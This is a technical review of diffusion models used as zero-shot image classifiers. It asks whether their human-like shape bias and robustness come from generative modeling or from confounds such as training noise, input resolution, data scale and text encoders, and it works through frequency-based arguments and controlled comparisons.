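# Why diffusion classifiers look robust: generative modeling, noise, resolution, data, architecture and text encoders

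## How does a diffusion model classify images, and what has been claimed for it?

A diffusion classifier uses an image generator to recognise objects. The generator is a diffusion model, a neural network that learns by removing random noise from captioned pictures. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen are built on such models. To classify a photograph, one adds noise to it, runs the model once with each candidate description ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), and picks the description that gives the best restoration. In 2023, two groups, at Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, showed that these models classify images reasonably well even though nobody trained them to name objects. A follow-up that year reported that diffusion classifiers came closer to human behaviour on distorted and misleading pictures than almost any earlier vision model.

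One explanation is that a generator has to learn what pictures of dogs look like, whereas an ordinary classifier needs to learn only whatever distinguishes dogs from the other classes in its training set. That may be right, but Imagen differs from an ordinary classifier in at least half a dozen other ways, and several of them could plausibly produce the same behaviour on their own.

### Two routes to a label

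An ordinary classifier is discriminative, meaning it directly learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class $y$ given the image $x$. A standard example is ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that researchers usually train on ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. Training reinforces any feature that helps separate the classes. In the opening example of *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023), the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, so the classifier may use grass as a cue for "cow" and fail on a cow at the beach.

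A generative classifier goes the other way round. It models $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the image given the class. Multiplying by $p(y)$, how common the class is, gives the joint distribution of images and labels, $p(x,y) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$, and Bayes' rule turns that into a decision:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')}$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so it can be ignored. If all classes are equally common, $p(y)$ can be ignored too, and the rule is to choose the class under which the image is most probable.

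The hope is that a model of $p(x \mid y)$ has to account for the whole image, so no single cue can determine the label. Vision scientists have long held a version of this view. Jaini and colleagues trace it to Hermann von Helmholtz, who argued in the nineteenth century that the brain infers the likely causes of what reaches the senses. Modeling $p(x \mid y)$ doesn't guarantee this benefit, though, because $x$ includes the background. If every cow in the training data stood on grass, the model could assign a photo of a cow on a beach a lower probability under "cow" than under "boat".

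### From denoising error to class score

Training a diffusion model works as follows. Take an image $x$, pick a noise level $t$ at random, draw a sample of random noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ runs from nearly 1, where the image is almost clean, to nearly 0, where it is almost all noise. The network receives the noisy image $x_t$, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the clean image or, equivalently, the noise. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction over many images and noise levels.

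Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, turn the trained model into a classifier without changing any of its weights:

1. Write each class name into a prompt, for instance "A bad photo of a dog".
2. Draw a noise level and some noise, and mix the noise into the test image.
3. Denoise this one noisy image separately under every prompt.
4. For each prompt, take the squared distance between the restored image and the original, and multiply it by a weight $w_t$ that depends on the noise level.
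5. Repeat with fresh noise, average the weighted errors for each class, and choose the class with the lowest average.

In symbols, with $\tilde x_\theta$ for the network's restoration:

$$\hat y = \arg\min_{y}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\!\left[\, w_t \,\lVert x - \tilde x_\theta(x_t, y, t)\rVert_2^2 \,\right]$$

Step 3 uses the same noisy image for all classes because the error varies widely from one noise sample to the next, while the difference in error between two prompts is fairly stable. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, by Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, also uses this technique and compares it to a paired test in statistics. Clark and Jaini report that it reduces computation roughly a hundredfold, and that discarding hopeless classes early reduces it by another factor of eight to ten. The method is still very slow, and neither group offers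 its classifier as a practical tool. With 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds to label one ImageNet image using Stable Diffusion.

Why should denoising error say anything about $p(x \mid y)$? The exact probability requires an integral over every path by which noise could have turned into $x$, and nobody can compute that. What one can compute is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a quantity that the log-probability can never fall below. For a diffusion model the ELBO is, apart from small terms that both groups drop, a constant minus the weighted denoising error:

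$$\log p_\theta(x \mid y) \;\geq\; C - \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\!\left[\, w_t \,\lVert x - \tilde x_\theta(x_t, y, t)\rVert_2^2 \,\right]$$

A lower error under "dog" therefore raises the lower bound on the probability of the image given "dog", and the classifier uses this bound in place of the probability. This is an approximation because the gap between the bound and the true probability may differ from class to class. It is also an approximation because the inequality in this plain form requires a particular set of weights, which isn't the set that classifies best.

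Clark and Jaini weighted each timestep by $w_t = \exp(-7t)$, a curve they designed by hand to resemble weights fitted to the labels of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images. On Caltech101, another object dataset, Imagen scored 62.0% with the weights derived from the bound and 68.9% with a hand-made curve of this kind. Stable Diffusion's score changed little, from 71.9% to 73.0%. Li and colleagues kept the weighting used in the model's training because they found that departing from it lowered accuracy. The timestep weighting is therefore a design choice, and it matters a fair amount for Imagen, whose good results come from Bayes' rule plus an adjustment made with classification accuracy in mind.

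### How the studies measure human-like vision

Most of the claims rest on one benchmark, model-vs-human, which Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) built from 17 image datasets in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Five of the datasets each contain one type of image: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, photographs restyled as paintings, and cue-conflict images. The other twelve contain photographs distorted by changes such as noise, blur, reduced contrast or rotation, mostly at several strengths. Ninety people in a laboratory sorted the images into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and airplane, over 85,120 trials. They saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern, to keep the comparison fair to networks that process an image in one pass. "Human-level" on this benchmark therefore means matching people who saw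 each image only briefly.

**Shape bias.** *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced cue-conflict images. It used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface look of another, to make 1,280 pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of a second. The best known shows a cat covered in elephant skin. People see a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. A classifier that answers with the shape class for 45 of 100 such images, the texture class for 15 and something else for 40 has a shape bias of 45/(45+15) = 75%, although it named the shape in fewer than half the pictures. A classifier with 75 shape answers, 25 texture answers and no others has the same score. Whether a higher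 score makes a classifier more robust is disputed.

**Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy** is the share of correct answers on test images that differ systematically from the training images, averaged over the benchmark's distortion levels and datasets. Random guessing among the 16 balanced categories would be right about 6% of the time.

**Error consistency.** Two observers can have equal accuracy and fail on entirely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed counting how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same image, and correcting that count for luck. If their accuracies are $p_i$ and $p_j$, chance alone gives agreement of

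$$c_{exp} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

and error consistency is Cohen's kappa, $\kappa = (c_{obs} - c_{exp})/(1 - c_{exp})$, where $c_{obs}$ is the agreement actually observed. Take a person who is right 90% of the time and a model that is right 80% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. If they agree on 80% of the images, $\kappa$ is 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23. Zero means no agreement beyond luck and 1 means identical errors.

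**Effective robustness.** Better classifiers tend to do better on everything, shifted images included. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore treat ordinary accuracy as a confounder. Their example has one model falling from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another falling from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher shifted accuracy, yet it lost 14 points where the first lost 5. To separate the two things they fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy across many ordinary models, and define effective robustness as whatever a model $f$ achieves above the curve:

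$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{shifted}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{standard}(f))$$

The model-vs-human scores carry no such correction.

### The headline results

Jaini and colleagues tested three text-to-image generators on all 17 datasets. Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models; Imagen works on raw pixels and Stable Diffusion on a compressed code of the image. Parti is also a generative classifier, but it generates an image one token at a time instead of denoising, so it gives an exact $p(x \mid y)$ in one pass. The comparison models include CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images to captions, and ViT-22B, a classifier with 22 billion parameters.

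| Model | Kind | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | generative, diffusion | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | generative, diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | generative, token by token | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 1 prompt | image–text matching | 80% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | image–text matching | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
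| ViT-22B (4 billion images) | discriminative | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| ViT-L (ImageNet-21K) | discriminative | 42% | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | discriminative | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Human observers average a shape bias of 96%, with individuals ranging from 92% to 99%. All three generators fall within or at the edge of that range, and no discriminative model in the comparison does.

The results in the other two columns are less dramatic. Imagen's OOD accuracy of 0.71 is close to the human level and far above ResNet-50's, but CLIP with 80 prompts equals it and two discriminative classifiers beat it. Parti, also a generative model, is two points better than ResNet-50. Imagen holds the record for error consistency, at 0.31. Stable Diffusion matches ViT-22B and is slightly below the better CLIP setting. Jaini and colleagues say that all of these models are still well below the error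 consistency between one person and another. All three generative models are considerably worse than people at classifying rotated images, and Imagen does badly on high-pass images, which keep fine detail and lose coarse structure.

Li and colleagues make a different kind of claim, using a comparison that controls for training data. Besides Stable Diffusion, they tested DiT, a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet, against discriminative models with the same training set. The DiT classifier got 77.3% on ordinary ImageNet, about the same as ResNet-50 (77.6%). On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, it got 19.6%, while ResNet-50 got 0.0% and the best baseline, a vision transformer, got 9.4%. They call this effective robustness. But ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so ResNet-50's score of zero results from how the dataset was built.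 Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann found that convolutional networks tend to fail on the same images, so the selection probably lowers the scores of other convolutional networks too. A classifier that merely made different errors would look good on such a test. On the study's two shifted datasets that were not filtered this way, DiT shows no clear advantage. It got 64.5% on ImageNetV2, where ResNet-50 got 63.2% and ResNet-101 got 66.8%, and 32.3% on ObjectNet, where they got 35.6% and 38.2%.

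*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) went further, reporting significant advantages for generative classifiers both in and out of distribution, on benchmarks of realistic shifts. A shortcut here is a cue such as the grass behind a cow. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared diffusion classifiers with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, using the same text encoder for both. The diffusion classifiers were better at matching attributes to objects, but they relied substantially more on the background, which is the kind of shortcut they were supposed to avoid, and on shortcuts involving the size and order of objects.

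### What else differs

The 78-point difference in shape bias between Imagen and ResNet-50 is the most quoted gap in this literature. Besides modeling $p(x \mid y)$ rather than $p(y \mid x)$, Imagen differs from ResNet-50 in the ways listed below. The Imagen details come from Clark and Jaini's appendix.

| | Imagen, as a classifier | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in training | on every image, at all levels | none |
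| Input size | 64 × 64 pixels | 224 × 224 pixels |
| Training data | about 860 million image–text pairs | about 1.3 million labelled photographs |
| Network | 2 billion parameters, with cross-attention between text and image | convolutional, about 25 million parameters |
| Text encoder | T5, a pre-trained language model | none |
| Work per test image | many noisy passes for each class | one clean pass |

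Each row is a confound, meaning a difference other than the one under study that could produce the result. Noise hides fine detail before it hides outlines, and texture is mostly fine detail. A 64 × 64 image has about a twelfth as many pixels as a 224 × 224 one, so much of the texture is lost before Imagen's classifier starts. (Imagen normally adds two networks that enlarge its output to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, but these classify poorly and the experiments leave them out.) The 2021 benchmark study found that enlarging the training set affected OOD robustness more than anything else it examined, including architecture. It also found that vision transformers had a higher shape bias than most convolutional networks. The text encoder's effect is harder to judge, though Clark and Jaini suspect that T5 accounts for part of Imagen's ability to match colours to objects.

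The prompt also belongs on the list. With the same weights, CLIP's shape bias drops from 80% to 57% when it averages over 80 phrasings of the prompt instead of using one. Jaini and colleagues ran the generators with only one prompt.

The researchers acknowledge that Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti differ in size, resolution and training data, "so the comparison is not perfect", and they name the language encoders as a possible confounding factor. Their appendix adds that "any differences between the models cannot currently be attributed to a single factor." Both remarks are only about differences among the three generators, and all three differ even more from a ResNet-50. The researchers also suspected that the noise in particular affected the results. To check, they trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images, which raised its shape bias a good deal.

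### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

This concern has a precedent. The 2021 study tested networks that had learned without labels, and one family, SimCLR, coped unusually well with noise and low contrast. SimCLR trains on images that have been heavily altered by cropping, recolouring and blurring. It had no advantage over supervised networks trained with the same alterations, which suggests that its robustness came from the alterations rather than from learning without labels.

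The equivalent test for diffusion classifiers needs two models with the same training images and labels, the same noise, the same input resolution, the same network as far as possible, and either the same text encoder or none. One model learns to restore the image given its class, and the other learns to predict the class from the image. Their ordinary accuracy should also match; otherwise, the comparison should use effective robustness. Any remaining difference may then be due to modelling $p(x \mid y)$. At least the last layers must differ, because a denoiser outputs an image and a classifier outputs a list of probabilities.

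A less resource-intensive experiment changes one thing at a time in an ordinary classifier, as with the noisy ResNet-50. This can show that noise or low resolution is enough to produce some shape bias without generative modelling, but not that noise causes Imagen's shape bias. It can also miss effects that need two ingredients at once, as in CLIP. The 2021 study found that CLIP's training objective gave very poor out-of-distribution results on a ResNet-50, so neither the objective nor the transformer alone explained why CLIP did so well.

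Some studies partly isolate the effect of generative training by comparing models within one family. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses joint energy-based models, in which a single network both classifies images and models their distribution, and a weight $\alpha$ sets how much the generative part counts in training. Shape bias rises steadily with $\alpha$ and reaches nearly 70% in the best hybrids, which is still far below 99%. This is decent evidence that generative training can push a network towards shape without web-scale captions or a language model. However, agreement with human errors was best at intermediate values of $\alpha$, not at the generative end.

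Nobody has run the full experiment on anything like Imagen. Clark and Jaini say that they would ideally have trained models of equal size on equal data, but that it was too expensive. The more tightly controlled comparisons therefore tend to use much smaller models, and applying their results to Imagen assumes that they hold at its scale, which no one has been able to check.

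## Why does noise hide texture?

Noise is the only difference between Imagen and a ResNet-50 that has a mathematical argument behind it. The noise in diffusion models is equally strong at every scale, while the signal in photographs is much stronger at coarse scales than at fine ones. A moderate amount of noise therefore hides the wrinkles in an elephant's skin but leaves its outline visible. If a diffusion classifier relies on images with this much noise, it could favour shape even if modeling $p(x \mid y)$ contributes nothing.

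### The cutoff frequency

Any image is a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of cycles that fit across the image, where a cycle is one light stripe plus one dark. Low frequencies carry the broad layout, and high frequencies carry textures such as fur and weave, along with the sharpness of edges. A cycle needs at least two pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide holds at most 112 cycles and one 64 pixels wide holds at most 32.

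The power at a frequency is the squared strength of its waves. In natural photographs, power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, so waves at ten times the frequency have about a hundredth of the power. Gaussian noise drawn independently for every pixel is called white because it has the same expected power at all frequencies. It therefore hides fine detail first, because the photograph has so little power there. In *Shaping Inductive Bias in Diffusion Models through Frequency-Based Noise Control*, Jiralerspong, Earnshaw and colleagues (2025) made noise with other spectra. Noise concentrated at high frequencies mostly removed sharpness and texture, while noise concentrated at low frequencies mostly damaged general shapes. They describe white noise as removing information evenly, which is right about the noise's power but not about its effect on a photograph.

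To see where, write $a$ for the $\bar\alpha_t$ of the previous section, so that the noisy image contains $\sqrt{a}$ times the photograph and $\sqrt{1-a}$ times the noise. Multiplying an image by a number multiplies its power by the square of that number. If the photograph has power $C/f^2$ and the noise has power $N$ at every frequency, the signal-to-noise ratio at frequency $f$ is

$$\mathrm{SNR}(f) = \frac{a\,C/f^2}{(1-a)\,N} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{C}{N f^2}$$

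Setting this to 1 gives the cutoff above which noise dominates:

$$f_c = \sqrt{\frac{C}{N}}\,\sqrt{\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

Suppose that signal and noise have equal power at 100 cycles per image when $a = 0.5$. Then $\sqrt{C/N}$ is 100, which determines the other cutoffs.

| $a$ | $\sqrt{a/(1-a)}$ | Cutoff (cycles per image) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |

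On a 224-pixel image, noise at $a = 0.9$ does not dominate at any frequency, because the image has no waves above 112 cycles. At $a = 0.01$, only the coarsest layout remains.

The figure of 100 is a convenient assumption, and the real value depends on the photograph's contrast and size. Shrinking a picture leaves its coarse waves about as strong as before, but leaves fewer pixels to average out the noise. Shrinking it from 224 to 64 pixels lowers the cutoff by a factor of 3.5, from 100 cycles to about 29, so the same noise level hides more of a small picture.

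The cutoff is also gradual. The best linear denoiser keeps a fraction SNR/(1+SNR) of each wave, which is 50% at the cutoff, 80% at half that frequency and 20% at twice that frequency. Some textures are coarse. Stripes that are eight pixels light and eight pixels dark make 14 cycles across a 224-pixel image. In the example above, they stay stronger than the noise until $a$ falls to about 0.02, when the noise also hides much of the outline.

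There is some direct evidence that coarse properties last longer as noise increases. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) trains classifiers to judge yes-or-no properties of CIFAR-10 images at six noise levels. At the third level, accuracy was 90.9% on a brightness property and 82.1% on edge density, compared with about 75% for always giving the more common answer. But accuracy on the two colour properties had fallen even further than accuracy on edges, to 77.5% and 80.8%, so frequency is not the only thing that determines what noise removes.

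### The texture-removal hypothesis

Clark and Jaini proposed that denoising is critical to removing the texture bias of supervised models. They relied mostly on visual evidence from Imagen's restorations of cue-conflict images, but also cited earlier work in which a diffusion model cleaned up images altered to fool a classifier. Jaini and colleagues noticed that the restored images usually lacked the texture cue. They suggested, more specifically, that denoising biases the model towards low frequencies and so towards the global structure of the image.

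On an image of a cat with elephant skin, the elephant prompt does not lower its error by adding wrinkles, even though the classifier compares each restoration with the original image, which still has its texture. Added wrinkles reduce the squared error only if they fall on the right pixels, and the noise has hidden where those are. If the true texture has power $P$, wrinkles of the same strength in unrelated places give an error of $2P$, while a smooth surface gives $P$. A network that minimises squared error therefore leaves the surface smooth under both prompts, and the missing texture adds the same amount to both scores. The outline is still partly visible, so the restorations under the two prompts can differ in how well they complete it.

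If this is right, models that classify blurred images well, despite the missing high frequencies, should also have a high shape bias. Across 60 models, Jaini and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of .59 between accuracy on blurred images and shape bias, and a rank correlation of .64. Imagen, the most shape-biased model, was about as accurate as people on blurred images but did poorly on high-pass images, which keep only fine detail.

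A correlation of .59 accounts for about 35% of the variance in shape bias. If the 60 models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about .40 to .73, but several are different sizes or versions of one design. Overall model quality could also produce part of the correlation, because a bigger model with more training data may do better on blurred pictures and rely more on shape for separate reasons. The analysis doesn't control for general accuracy. Jaini and colleagues say the correlation is no evidence of a causal link, so they then trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images.

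Jaini and colleagues also cite *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) as consistent with their finding. That study added noise to one of seven frequency bands at a time and measured how much it took to reduce a network's accuracy to 50%. The resulting curve shows the range of frequencies the network depends on. Across 76 networks, shape bias was related to the width of this range. But a network can depend on a wide range without preferring low frequencies, so the support is less direct than Jaini and colleagues suggest.

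*On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (Premkumar, 2025) provides better support. Most of the information stored in a pixel-based diffusion model goes into fine detail, because neighbouring pixels have to agree very closely before a surface looks right. Little of that detail helps to tell classes apart. Premkumar measured the information that images and labels share by squaring the difference between the network's predictions with and without the label, then adding it up over noise levels. The parts of the predictions that resolve fine detail are nearly the same in both cases, so they largely cancel.

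In another experiment, Premkumar attached an encoder, a second network that learned to give the diffusion model a summary of the image, and varied the range of noise levels at which the summary could influence it. The model picked up little or no class information from textures.

This fits the hypothesis well, but it seems at odds with an ordinary ResNet-50's ability to classify many images correctly from texture alone. The likely explanation is that "texture" has two meanings here. Premkumar's textures are relations between neighbouring pixels, while the elephant skin in a cue-conflict image is a larger pattern, some of which may survive a good deal of noise.

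### Which noise levels decide the class?

The explanation so far depends on the classifier basing its decision on images noisy enough to have lost their texture, but the timestep weighting seems to contradict this. Clark and Jaini let $t$ run from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise) and weight the error by $\exp(-7t)$. Half of the total weight then falls on the lowest tenth of the noise levels, where the texture is almost intact, and 97% falls on the lower half.

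But the weight alone doesn't decide anything. As Li and colleagues point out, classification depends only on differences in error between classes. Between "cat" and "elephant" the classifier chooses "cat" if

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\,w_t\,\Delta_t\,\big] > 0, \qquad \Delta_t = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\lVert x - \tilde x_\theta(x_t, \text{elephant}, t)\rVert_2^2 - \lVert x - \tilde x_\theta(x_t, \text{cat}, t)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

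so the influence of a noise level is its weight times the difference $\Delta_t$. Take some invented numbers. At $t = 0.1$ the weight is 0.50, and suppose "elephant" has the lower error by 0.002. At $t = 0.5$ the weight is only 0.03, but suppose "cat" has the lower error by 0.1. The products are 0.001 for "elephant" and 0.003 for "cat", so the noisier level wins despite having about a sixteenth of the weight.

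We should expect differences that small on nearly clean images. A denoiser that ignored the prompt and only rescaled the noisy image would have an error of $(1-a)/a$ per pixel. At $a = 0.99$ that is about 0.01, which leaves very little room for the error to differ between prompts.

The curve $\exp(-7t)$ gives nearly clean images less weight than the standard training loss does. When the error is measured on the restored image, as in Clark and Jaini, the training loss has the weight $a/(1-a)$. (Li and colleagues weight all levels equally, but they measure the error in the predicted noise, which is $a/(1-a)$ times the error in the predicted image, so their weighting is equivalent.) This weight grows without limit as the noise vanishes, reaching 99 at $a = 0.99$ and 999 at $a = 0.999$, while $\exp(-7t)$ never rises above 1. The training weight exactly offsets the shrinking error of the simple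 rescaling denoiser, so nearly clean images can have as much influence as noisy ones under the training loss.

That appears to be why it works for Imagen. Clark and Jaini report that Imagen tends to classify inaccurately at very small noise levels. On Caltech101 it scored only 56.1% with the training weights, 13 points less than with the hand-made curve (in this case $\exp(-6t)$). Weights that they fitted to labelled examples scored just 1 point higher than that curve. The weights derived from the likelihood bound don't fully fit this pattern, because they also lean towards low noise but did better than the training weights.

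So the weighting is compatible with the texture-removal hypothesis, and the accuracies suggest that Imagen's useful decisions come from moderate noise, although those accuracies are for ordinary photographs. Jaini and colleagues give Imagen's shape bias for only one weighting. Because the classifier computes a separate error at each noise level, one could test the hypothesis by measuring shape bias at each level separately. If the hypothesis is right, shape bias should be low where the image is nearly clean and rise as the cutoff falls.

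The same reasoning applies to Imagen's failure on high-pass images. Jaini and colleagues suggest that $\exp(-7t)$ may be responsible because it gives more weight to lower noise levels, and is "thus bad at extracting decisions for high-frequency images." As stated, this is backwards, because high frequencies survive at low noise levels and extra weight there should help. In the worked example, an image with nothing below 33 cycles is lost in the noise by $a = 0.1$, while an ordinary photograph still has its outline.

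The weighting may explain Imagen's low accuracy on high-pass images, because $\exp(-7t)$ gives less weight than the training weights do to the only noise levels at which these images are legible. If so, scoring the images again with the training weights should raise Imagen's accuracy. If accuracy stays low, Imagen more likely can't use fine detail even when it is visible, as its poor accuracy at small noise levels already suggests. Input size could also be the cause. Imagen receives 64-pixel images, while Stable Diffusion and Parti, which are both more accurate on high-pass images, receive 512-pixel and 256-pixel images.

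### Accuracy by timestep

The timestep measurements that follow mostly use Stable Diffusion, whose schedule has 1,000 steps from nearly clean to nearly pure noise. When Li and colleagues classified cat and dog breeds using a single timestep per class, accuracy was highest near $t = 500$. With more samples, however, spreading timesteps evenly over the whole range beat every other strategy they tried, while accuracy improved slowly when they repeatedly sampled only 475, 500 and 525. Timesteps at the extremes classify poorly alone but seem to improve accuracy when combined with those in the middle.

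Some of that benefit may be due to luck in the noise. *Noise Matters* (2025) reports that with Stable Diffusion 2.0, using five timesteps together gives around 23% higher accuracy than using $t = 500$ alone. Its own method keeps $t = 500$ and learns a good noise pattern from a few labelled images. Adding the other timesteps to that method improved accuracy by only about 12%, to 5.4% above the ordinary five-timestep classifier. If these figures are percentage points, a well-chosen noise pattern at one timestep already gives about 16 of the 23 points. Some of those 16 may come from fitting the pattern to labels, so this is only a rough guide to how much the other noise levels add.

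The best timesteps also depend on the model and the images. Clark and Jaini found that the weights they learned were similar across datasets and transferred well from one to another. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that this holds generally. It tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3-m (a newer model that uses a transformer instead of a convolutional network) on ten datasets that require matching captions to objects, attributes, positions and counts. With 30 evenly spaced timesteps, 3-m was the worst classifier, with 39% accuracy against 43% for the earlier models, although it is the best at generating such scenes.

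Version 3-m was particularly sensitive to the choice of timesteps. Learning the timestep weights from 5% of the target dataset removed much of its disadvantage. The researchers connect this sensitivity to domain gap, which is how far the test images are from the pictures the model produces. To isolate the gap, they had each model classify pictures generated by all three models. Each model did well on its own pictures and much worse on the others', and 3-m was again affected most. Reweighting the timesteps helped most when the gap was large.

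Cats with elephant skin are presumably very different from anything in the training data of Imagen or Stable Diffusion. The measured shape bias could therefore depend a good deal on a weighting that Clark and Jaini designed using CIFAR-100.

The kind of category probably matters too. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) finds that, as noise decreases step by step during generation, the model determines an image's broad group of classes while the noise strength $\sigma$ falls from 2.4 to 1.6, and its individual class around 1.1. If $\sigma$ is, as usual, the standard deviation of the noise added to an unscaled image, the cutoff frequency is proportional to $1/\sigma$ and roughly doubles as $\sigma$ falls from 2.4 to 1.1. The study identifies the broad group with a classifier that performs poorly at high noise, so the model may determine the group earlier than measured.

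Human vision shows a similar order. In *Object categorization in finer levels requires higher spatial frequencies* (2017), low frequencies gave the highest accuracy for the broadest categories at every noise level, while narrower categories needed higher frequencies. The 16 categories of the model-vs-human benchmark are broader than cat breeds, so they plausibly tolerate more noise than Li and colleagues' peak at $t = 500$ suggests.

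### Stable Diffusion adds its noise to a code

Stable Diffusion adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the image, called the latent representation, rather than in the pixels. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, produces this representation by turning the 512 × 512 picture into a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position. Each position stands for a patch of 8 × 8 pixels.

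The derivation of the cutoff relied on the $1/f^2$ spectrum of photographs, which the grid may not have. Even if it does, the same pattern can have different frequencies in the picture and in the grid. Suppose an elephant's flank has wrinkles repeating every four pixels. In the picture, their frequency is 128 cycles per image width, well into the range that noise hides early. But every patch of the flank contains much the same wrinkles, so the encoder may give all of them nearly the same four numbers. In the grid, the texture would then be a large uniform region, which is a low frequency, and noise would hide it late.

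Stable Diffusion's accuracy on Caltech101 barely changed with the weighting, while Imagen's ranged over 14 points. Clark and Jaini's intuition is that this is because Imagen diffuses pixels and Stable Diffusion diffuses latents. Stable Diffusion also handles high-pass images much better than Imagen with the same weighting, $\exp(-7t)$, yet its shape bias is nearly as high.

The frequency argument and Premkumar's analysis are about models that work on pixels, but Li and colleagues, *Noise Matters* and Jeong and colleagues measured timesteps in models that work on latents. For Imagen, which the frequency argument fits best, the published evidence on noise levels is mainly Clark and Jaini's comparison of weightings. For Stable Diffusion, researchers would first need to find out how noise affects texture in the latent grid, either by decoding noisy grids or by training a classifier to read shape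 and texture from them at each noise level.

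## What does training on noisy images do for an ordinary classifier?

If noise hides texture, training an ordinary classifier on noisy photographs should make it rely more on shape, even though it never learns to generate images. Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, while its accuracy on the model-vs-human images stayed about the same. When they also added noise to the test images, its shape bias reached 78%, but its accuracy fell sharply. These results are good evidence that noise can make a classifier favour shape, but they do much less to explain why diffusion classifiers are accurate on distorted images.

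### The noise recipe

The network, photographs and labels were the standard ones for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Whenever a photograph came up in training, the code drew a number $a$ at random between 0 and 1 and mixed in fresh noise using the diffusion formula:

$$x' = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon, \qquad a \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)$$

The network then had to name the class of the noisy image $x'$. The only other alterations were random cropping and mirroring.

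Jaini and colleagues drew $a$ this way so that the noise would not completely destroy most images, but it is still heavy. They left pixel values between 0 and 1, which gives ImageNet photographs a standard deviation of about 0.23, while the noise $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of 1. At $a = 0.5$ the noise is more than four times as strong as the picture, and it is stronger than the picture in about 95% of the training images. Many of these images remain recognisable because the noise averages out over larger areas. But the noise has a standard deviation below 0.1 in only about 1% of training images, so the network hardly ever trains on a clean photograph.

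The match with Imagen's noise is only approximate. Diffusion models usually scale pixels from −1 to 1, which doubles the image's contrast and therefore the cutoff frequency at a given $a$. Imagen's smaller images lower the cutoff by a factor of 3.5. Together, these make Imagen's cutoff a little over half the ResNet-50's, so the same $a$ hides more detail in Imagen's images. Imagen also receives the noise level as an input, while a standard ResNet-50 must infer it from the image.

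Classifying noisy images is harder, so Jaini and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, or passes through ImageNet, instead of the usual 90. They did not tune any setting to raise shape bias, which makes the result more convincing, since a search over noise strengths might well have produced a higher number by luck.

### Training on noise versus testing on noise

| | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with humans |
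|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Noise in training only | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Noise in training and at test | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |

Training on noisy images adds 36 points of shape bias even when the test images are clean, so those points must come from what the network learned. The other 21 points appear only when the test images are noisy too. They are harder to interpret because noise can hide texture. Someone who sees a cat with elephant skin through frosted glass will call it a cat because the skin isn't visible, whether or not they prefer shape to texture.

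Shape bias can also rise while the number of shape answers falls. Suppose that on 100 clean cue-conflict images, the network gives 40 shape answers, 30 texture answers and 30 others. Its shape bias is 40/70, or 57%. If with noise it gives 32 shape answers, 9 texture answers and 59 others, its shape bias rises to 32/41, or 78%. These counts are invented because Jaini and colleagues report only the ratio, but the fall in OOD accuracy from 0.57 to 0.43 makes something like this likely.

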